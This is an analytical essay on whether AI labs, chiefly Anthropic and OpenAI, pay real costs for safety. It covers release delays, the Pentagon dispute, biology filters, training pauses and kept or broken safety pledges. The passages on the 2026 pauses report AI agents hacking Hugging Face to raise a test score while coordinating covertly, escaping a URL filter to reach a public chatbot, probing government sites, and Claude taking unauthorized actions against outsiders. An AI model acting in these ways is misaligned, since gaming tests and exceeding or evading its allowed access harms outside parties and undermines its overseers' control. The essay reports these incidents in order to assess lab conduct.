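The two accounts give different top guesses, 100,000 and a million. There may have been a betting pool as well as a poll, or the person who mentioned a million may not have placed a bet. Either way, within five days ChatGPT had at least 20 times as many users as most people in the Slack poll expected.

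Employees had reasons for their low guesses. The team told The Verge that people in the field saw chatbots as a neglected area with no successful precedents. OpenAI had shown one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, and it drew almost no attention. Meta had just withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, because it made up research. OpenAI also gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of the staff. Only about 10% of them used it every day, although two used it for 12 to 16 hours at a time.

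OpenAI nearly didn't launch ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 *Forbes* article reporting that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They came back to it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told *Forbes*.

All of these people were speaking in hindsight, and surprise suits OpenAI because critics accuse it of starting a reckless race, and it looks less to blame if its success was unexpected. But what OpenAI did at the time supports their account. It released ChatGPT for free, announced it with a blog post and a tweet, and had so little computing capacity ready that users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours. OpenAI would probably have prepared more capacity if it had expected a million users.

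On the day ChatGPT launched, Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". He seems to have believed that people would one day talk to computers all the time, but not that this demonstration would make them start.

### What Anthropic's leaders expected

No known public record shows how much Amodei or his co-founders expected Claude to earn if they released it in 2022. The closest evidence is Brown's recollection in The Light Cone's *Anthropic Co-founder* that the founders "didn't know if we were necessarily going to make a product", or what any products would look like. They are therefore unlikely to have had a detailed sales forecast.

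OpenAI's low guesses are a reasonable guide to what people at Anthropic believed, since Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and had seen the same earlier chatbots fail. Anthropic also had fewer staff and was much less well known, so it had even less reason to expect a million users in a week.

But Anthropic's own explanation suggests that its employees thought Claude might succeed. They reportedly worried that releasing it would set off an arms race, and they could hardly have worried about that if they had been certain the public would ignore it. The more we believe this explanation, the more success they must have thought possible, and the more they must have known they might be giving up.

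There are two plausible reasons the founders could have feared starting a race while having low commercial hopes. Claude could have started one just by impressing the heads of a few rival labs, who might have been alarmed even by a demonstration that earned nothing. Or the founders may have thought success unlikely but its consequences bad enough to avoid, as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. In both cases Amodei would have been giving up a modest chance of a large business, which is a real sacrifice but much smaller than the one he described in 2026.

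Anthropic could settle the question by publishing emails, board papers or a business plan from that summer. If they showed that the founders expected a large income and still chose to wait, the case for their sincerity would be much stronger.

### From the act to the motive

Likelihood ratios, introduced earlier, can show how much depends on this missing forecast. Suppose a company is either safety-minded and will give up money to reduce danger, or profit-minded and withholds a product only when that is good for business. The numbers in this example are invented.

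In the first scenario, nobody expected much from a chatbot. A safety-minded firm would then withhold it with probability 0.9, because it would lose little by waiting. A profit-minded firm might well withhold it too, with probability 0.6, since it could be short of servers, want a more polished product or fear an embarrassing flop. Out of 100 firms of each type, 90 safety-minded firms and 60 profit-minded ones would withhold their chatbots, so 60% of the firms that did so would be safety-minded. Someone who initially thought the two types equally likely should therefore raise their estimate that the firm is safety-minded only from 50% to 60%.

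Now assume that everyone expected the chatbot to earn billions. Some safety-minded firms would give in to temptation, or decide that the money would pay for a lot of safety research, so the probability that such a firm withholds falls to 0.7. For a profit-minded firm, it falls much further, to 0.05. Out of 100 firms of each type, 70 safety-minded firms and 5 profit-minded ones would withhold the chatbot, so 93% of the firms that withhold it are safety-minded.

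In both cases the firm withholds the product and eventually loses the same amount of money, but the amount it expected to lose differs. This matters because a profit-minded firm has little reason to release a product when it expects the stakes to be low, and an overwhelming reason when it expects them to be high.

Since we don't know what Anthropic's leaders expected, it makes sense to average the two cases. If there was a 1 in 4 chance that they foresaw billions, whichever type of firm they ran, a safety-minded firm would withhold the chatbot with probability 0.85 (a quarter of 0.7 plus three quarters of 0.9), and a profit-minded one with probability of about 0.46. Learning that Anthropic withheld it would then raise the probability that the firm was safety-minded from 50% to 65%. The table also shows the results for people who start out more suspicious or more trusting.

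| Belief beforehand that the firm is safety-minded | If little was expected | If there was a 1 in 4 chance that it foresaw billions | If billions were expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 31% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 93% |
| 80% | 86% | 88% | 98% |

The delay should not persuade a determined sceptic unless Anthropic's leaders expected the chatbot to make a fortune. Somebody who already trusted Amodei, perhaps because he was worrying about AI in 2013, would reach a high figure without it. In the middle column, everyone's estimate shifts in Anthropic's favour by around 10 percentage points, which seems about right for a decision that fits the company's stated values but may not have looked expensive.

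People can reasonably dispute the 0.6. If few profit-minded start-ups in 2022 would have withheld a model as good as Claude, the delay is stronger evidence than the table shows. A young company with an impressive product normally shows it off, if only to attract investors and recruits. Replacing 0.6 with 0.3 raises the even-odds result from 60% to 75%, even if nobody expected the product to earn billions. But Anthropic had just raised $580 million and had little need to impress anyone that summer.

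The division into two types is also too simple, because the founders may have been both concerned about safety and short of servers. If so, withholding the chatbot would have been an easy decision. Later delays, when the leaders knew how much their models could earn, are a better test of what they will give up for safety.

### Whether keeping Claude back slowed anyone down

Claude may have sped up ChatGPT's launch even though Anthropic hadn't released Claude. In the same *Atlantic* article, Hao and Warzel reported that rumours spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff they would have to launch one within weeks. The Verge cites a *New York Times* report that some of the team worried competitors would reach the market first, but it doesn't name those competitors.

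Claude can't have given OpenAI the idea for ChatGPT, which grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers. Anthropic hadn't trained Claude by then. Claude could only have affected the timing, and OpenAI's staff have given other reasons for that. *Forbes* mentioned the excitement over image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Two members of the team told The Verge that the co-founder John Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. Rumours about Anthropic probably added to the pressure, but nobody has shown that OpenAI would have waited without them.

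If OpenAI had waited, it might have held the chatbot until GPT-4, a much better model that some of the team wanted to use for the debut, came out in March 2023. If so, the rumours brought the race forward by three or four months, about as long as Amodei thinks Anthropic's restraint delayed it.

These estimates start from different alternatives, so they don't simply cancel out. Amodei compares what happened with a world in which Anthropic released Claude in the summer of 2022, where the race probably would have begun sooner. If Anthropic had never built Claude, the race might have begun later. Anthropic's reason for building Claude was that some safety research works only on large models. But the company had also written that it must make every effort to keep such research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. Withholding Claude from the public was part of that effort,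 but it couldn't stop people at a rival lab from hearing that Claude existed.

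## Safety decisions since then that cost money

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done over the previous year. Amodei replied on X on 21 October with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer and had been "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz sets out both lists.

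Four of Calvin's complaints were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, used much of that power to speed up AI research, and let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also complained that the company had loosened its safety rules and written a weaker set alongside them. His other complaints concerned the remark about doing safety from second place, the draft bill, and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, an explanation it later walked back.

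Amodei's list includes several lobbying efforts, such as Anthropic's part in a California safety law and its support for limits on chip exports to China. It also includes the delay of the Mythos models, strict biology filters, a dispute with the US Defense Department, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, long public reports on the models' risks, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

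He also replied to Calvin, calling the four items about speed ordinary business that predated his September call for a slowdown, and conceding that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. The dates are a weak defence, because by September Amodei had been warning of catastrophe for years. But both lists can be accurate, since Anthropic can give up revenue in some decisions and spend far larger sums on building AI faster in others. Each man also picked his own examples, so neither list shows how Anthropic usually decides when safety and revenue conflict. We can learn more from the individual decisions if we judge each by what it seemed likely to cost at the time, as with the chatbot of 2022.

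### Mythos, February to June 2026

According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners, who used the models to defend computer systems. Amodei's reason was that the models were very good at breaking into software, so the company wanted stronger safeguards before criminals could get access to them. He thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

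Anthropic probably gave up less than four months of sales, because a lab needs some weeks to test any new model before selling it. OpenAI also delayed GPT-4 for seven months for alignment testing, according to mtslive in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*.

The expected cost of delaying a model's release is much clearer than in 2022. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, so its leaders knew what a better model could earn. They also knew the company could afford to wait because its older models were selling well.

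There are three obvious commercial explanations for the delay:

- **Publicity.** Anthropic filed to list on the stock market in June, and a model too dangerous to sell makes a good story for investors. But the company had its story in April, when it announced the restriction, and every further week of waiting cost sales without adding much to it.
- **Scarce computing power.** Large models are expensive to run, and a company that signs deals for $500 billion worth of computing power is evidently short of it. However, a firm that only wanted to ration a scarce product would normally raise the price and sell to the highest bidders. Anthropic chose its customers by what they would use the model for.
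- **An unfinished product.** The partners could use Mythos, so it worked. It did lack safeguards, but a model that helps customers commit crimes is unfinished from a lawyer's point of view as well as a safety researcher's. A purely commercial firm might have waited for the same safeguards, though perhaps with less patience.

The choice of partners is the best evidence for Amodei's explanation. Some evidence also suggests that the lead was worth having. In early October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Chinese developers took about eight months to catch up on this skill, and Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for half of that time. But the comparison comes from Anthropic, which has reasons to talk up Chinese competition, and American rivals were probably closer behind.

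After Anthropic's June release, the White House shut down the company's flagship models, according to a timeline Stan published on 16 June. Mowshowitz calls this the takedown of Fable 5 and says the government acted in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" and permanently damaged relations with America's allies. The shutdown was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

Any revenue Anthropic lost in the shutdown is not evidence of its motives, because the government imposed the loss. But Stan thinks no other AI company has had its warnings used against it so brutally. If that's right, warnings are riskier for a company than the hype argument implies. The shutdown was the first time the government had used such a power on a model, so Anthropic may not have foreseen the risk when it gave its earlier warnings.

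### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei refused. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic sued, and a federal court granted it an injunction in March.

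Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 2% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The label was a far bigger threat, because many of the largest American companies sell to the armed forces and might have had to stop using Claude in that work. Officials had threatened to apply the label before Amodei gave his final answer, so he knew he was risking much more than the contract.

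The refusal also brought in customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days. Publicity is unlikely to have been Amodei's only motive, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a surge in app downloads would have been poor compensation for losing every customer with a defence contract.

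A better commercial explanation is that Anthropic needed to keep its staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. If he had given in to the Pentagon, some of his best researchers might have left, and in AI a few dozen people can be worth more than $200 million. This explanation applies to nearly everything on his list. It means that the company got some of its money back, but it doesn't make the decisions insincere.

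The dispute is therefore strong evidence that Amodei will take a large risk for a stated principle, but weaker evidence that he fears an AI catastrophe. Many people object to mass surveillance without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### Biology filters and Chinese customers

Anthropic blocks Claude from answering many questions about biology in case the answers help somebody make a weapon. Amodei justified this in his reply to Calvin by saying the company had seen worrying results in uplift trials, which test whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, and had blocked what looked like real attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

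The filters also stop harmless work. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He didn't say how much business the company had lost, but drug companies and laboratories are natural customers for AI.

A selfish fear of lawsuits and scandal can't easily explain why Anthropic is stricter than other labs. Either could ruin the company if a terrorist made a pathogen with Claude's help, but other labs run the same risk, and their filters must be looser if their salespeople can win customers by pointing to Anthropic's. Fear could explain the difference if Anthropic's leaders think the danger is greater than their rivals do, but that is more or less what sincerity would mean here. A scandal would also do more harm to a company that advertises its caution, which weakens the argument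 a little.

The filters cost Anthropic money every time they turn away a paying biologist, even after people stop writing about them. *Decoding Intentions* calls an ongoing cost like this an installment cost. A firm that only wanted to look careful could have announced strict filters and then quietly loosened them when customers complained.

The cost of Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms is clearer. Amodei said during the Pentagon dispute that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was a noticeable share of its revenue at the time.

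However, the policy also protects Anthropic's business. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, and this is harder if they can't buy access. The refusal also pleases politicians of both American parties. A firm with no particular fear of AI might well have done the same to protect a strong lead, or because it sincerely feared China. The decision probably cost a lot of money, but it is weak evidence that Amodei believes his warnings of catastrophe.

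The other two items on the list that don't involve lobbying are even weaker evidence of sincerity. Risk reports take up staff time, but they also reassure business customers. A gift of 5% of the stock is very generous, but it doesn't slow AI development, and rich companies with no views on extinction also give money away.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models several times in 2026, always after something had gone wrong. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI also disclosed that month that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows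 for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

On 18 August OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company's reasons were the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI had held back finished models before, but mtslive notes that this was the first time in its ten-year history that it had paused training over safety.

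OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not give an amount. It said monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. The monitoring will continue for much longer than two weeks.

The August pause is very weak evidence that OpenAI is sincere, because any firm with competent lawyers would have stopped the runs that could reach the internet. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI didn't seem to know that they had built a message board and worked together on the hack. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that keeping a close eye on what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's decision to keep the largest run on hold is slightly stronger evidence of sincerity.

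The September pause followed a smaller accident. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that controls internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system for other gaps by attacking it. OpenAI later said the pause ended on 1 October.

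The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that staff were dealing with it three minutes later. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running, so OpenAI lost no immediate sales. But it abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one, so whatever computing power the old run had used was wasted.

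This pause is better evidence of real caution than the August one, because OpenAI went further than the accident required. A lab that cared only about lawsuits could have closed the gap and restarted the other runs. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. A dramatic gesture was useful to OpenAI that day, even though Trump said the same week that America wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

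Two weeks earlier, Sacks had dared the labs to slow down on their own. OpenAI's slowdown didn't quite meet that challenge. No law required it, but it came only after an accident, and the general pause the company announced on 25 September ended within a week.

### Anthropic's summer pauses and the other labs

Anthropic responded to its own accidents in much the same way. After disclosing three incidents in July, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped building new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company announced these measures on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI's statement. By then, most of the reinforcement learning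 had resumed.

An insincere lab would have had the same reasons to react to accidents like these, so Anthropic's summer pauses deserve no more credit than OpenAI's August one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called such changes of pace "a good first step" but told Fortune (2026) that the world needed slowdowns it could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

Meta disclosed a similar accident in August. A model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. Meta isn't known to have paused anything as a result. Google DeepMind and xAI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, aren't known to have paused anything either. They may have had fewer accidents, or handled them in private. But Hassabis and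 Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and so far the endorsement has had no publicly visible cost to their companies.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay that no accident had forced. News reports differed on what he was delaying. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) described a delay in training, although the article's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions a release.

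Amodei writes in his essay that pretraining of Anthropic's next model has moved from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He doesn't announce a separate pause on releases in that passage, though the next model will presumably come out later as a result. Readers may have confused the two because he also mentions pausing model launches among the voluntary steps the company has taken, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

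Amodei said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to a footnote in the essay, Anthropic hasn't paused its smaller research projects, which will let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026).

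Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In his group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He was more impressed by a promise in Amodei's essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. If the company kept that up throughout a period of very rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

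Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is talking about Anthropic's competitive position and Lifland about when AI becomes dangerous. A product released six weeks late can lose a lot of customers even if the research behind it hardly slows down. But the gap between their estimates suggests that Anthropic is losing business for very little safety, apart from whatever its security and alignment work achieves.

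Investors didn't seem to expect the decision to cost Anthropic much either. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is limited evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which could have attracted buyers on its own. Amodei also couldn't have known how the market would react. But the rise makes it hard to argue that the announcement hurt the company.

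The delay may have cost Anthropic little. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training during the delay, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic was risking less of its position than usual. The timing also suited Anthropic, because it had already collected $81 billion from its share sale and the delay will end around the time that a new Congress, to which Amodei is proposing a law, takes its seats.

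A third reader replied that Amodei had committed himself so publicly that if the pause were fake, somebody inside would probably expose it. That is a fair point, and more than 100 reassigned engineers would be hard to invent. But employees would have little to expose if the company had already planned a gap between training runs and Amodei described it as a delay. Internal training schedules from before November would show whether the pause delayed training, and so would a decision in January to wait longer because the safety work wasn't finished.

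### What an insincere firm could have copied

An insincere firm could have published similar risk reports at the cost of some staff time. It would also have stopped training after its agents hacked someone, as OpenAI did in July and August and Anthropic did over the summer, because continuing would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about money. It might have turned away Chinese customers to protect its lead. For now, the November delay belongs in the same group as these decisions, because a firm that already had a gap in its training schedule could have announced the same delay at almost no cost. OpenAI's September pause would have cost an insincere firm somewhat more, because it covered much more than the training run that went wrong.

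The Mythos delay is harder to attribute to commercial motives. A firm interested only in publicity could have got most of it by withholding the model for a few weeks, and a firm short of computing power wouldn't have chosen its customers by profession. The biology filters and the refusal to yield to the Pentagon are harder still to explain this way. A purely commercial firm would have had good reason to loosen the filters once rivals began using them to win customers, and to compromise with the Pentagon before risking a blacklisting.

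These three decisions make it more likely that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about criminals, terrorists and governments misusing AI. They have much less to do with Amodei's most frightening warning, that AI systems might escape human control and take over. The decisions that address that danger are the pauses after accidents, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, and so far those have been cheap, forced or too recent to judge.

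## Which safety promises have been kept

A delay shows what a company will give up on one occasion, while a promise is supposed to commit it in advance. Most safety promises are in writing, so anyone can compare them with what the company did next.

People who accuse a lab of breaking its word can mean different things. A company breaks a promise if it acts against the wording while the wording is in force. If it changes the wording first, it has revised the promise, which can be nearly as bad. Suppose Pavel has promised to repay his sister in June, and in May he tells her that he has changed the terms. He hasn't missed a payment, but only she could release him from the promise, and he didn't ask her. Labs usually warn readers that they may update their safety policies, so a revision isn't automatically a betrayal. Sometimes people accuse a company of breaking a promise that it never made.

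### Three report cards

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do.

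*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 16 companies separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

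The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies scored at most two thirds each, so the average can't exceed 21%.

This method gives a company that doesn't disclose a precaution the same score as one that doesn't take it. That is harsh on companies in the area of security, where disclosing precautions helps attackers. Elsewhere the scoring is generous. Half the companies don't generate audio or images with AI, but they got full marks for labelling them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All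 16 companies published what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024 the labs made a more demanding promise. Each would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" was the commitment if it couldn't keep the risks below them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the eventual 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the safety framework they had promised. These are plainly broken promises, and they get much less attention than the American labs' conduct. The French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026.

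In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have reached 54%, so the low scores don't only reflect the use of standards from older industries. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

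These percentages measure how firmly companies have committed themselves on paper, so a lab can score well by promising things it doesn't do, or poorly if it takes precautions without publishing them. The wording still affects whether anyone can check the promises later. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments almost impossible to break.

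The broadest assessment is the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades, and no company got more than a C+.

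| Lab | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | Overall safety grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It has also taken a side in the debate, since it organised the 2023 letter asking labs to pause. A company's grade depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One reviewer founded Encode, where Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, works, but the panel still ranked Anthropic first.

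All three studies put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Meta, and the two that covered xAI put both companies ahead of xAI too. But only Wang and colleagues directly tested whether companies had kept their promises, and their evidence stops at the end of 2024. Several of the best-known disputes are about later events or about things that companies don't publish.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

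Both men resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never delivered what it pledged. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team had never come close to using the promised 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

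OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded. According to Fortune (2024), the company committed a fifth of the computing resources it already had, excluding any it bought later. If its capacity doubled every year, to take an invented figure, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would be only 2.5% of what it had three years later. The promise would therefore have become easier to keep as capacity grew, which makes the failure to keep it harder to excuse.

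OpenAI has not answered Kahn's sources by publishing how much computing power the team received, and unless it does, the reasonable conclusion is that it broke this promise. Its four years had barely started, and people elsewhere in the company also worked on safety, but a company that meant to catch up later would probably not have disbanded the team.

Altman may still have been sincere in July 2023. Chips were scarce, ChatGPT needed many of them, and every month OpenAI had to choose between serving customers and supplying a research project with no deadline before 2027. Critics who think commercial pressure determines what companies do would expect a sincere promise to fail this way.

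### Late paperwork at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. Google told TechCrunch that it hadn't published one yet because the release was "experimental". It published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller account later.

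By then anybody with a Google account could use the model, though Google called it "experimental". In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google seems to have done safety work but published it weeks late. That broke a promise to inform the public, but it was much less serious than skipping the tests would have been.

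xAI has a worse record. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the final version didn't appear until August. In July it had released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version no longer contained them.

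A company may have good reasons to drop a threshold, for instance if the test behind it turns out to be too easy. xAI's was only in a draft, so dropping it counts as a revision, but the missing model card was a broken promise. Thresholds are meant to trigger action when a model crosses them, yet by 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nobody at xAI with defined authority to act on the remaining ones, and called them "effectively non-binding".

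### What Anthropic's scaling policy used to require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has caused more argument than any other safety promise, partly because the company promoted it so heavily. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own safeguards. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready.

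Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy and said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic also ruled out treating a model as safer because competitors' models were just as dangerous. It wrote that the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

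Anthropic's policy always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company originally reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, in the last version before the rewrite, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

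On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. It has made smaller changes since. The table compares the earlier versions with the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Anthropic must pause training or delay release | Anthropic must delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards. Otherwise it may go ahead |
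| Rivals are careless | No excuse at first, except in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, a possible reason to lower safeguards | The main reason for no longer promising to pause |
| A model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Governments might steal a very capable model | Stronger security at a later level, which Anthropic never fully defined | Stronger security is a recommendation for the whole industry |
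| The public wants to know the risks | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and looks likely to speed it up further. For less capable models, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing if that made its models safer, but it doesn't have to pause.

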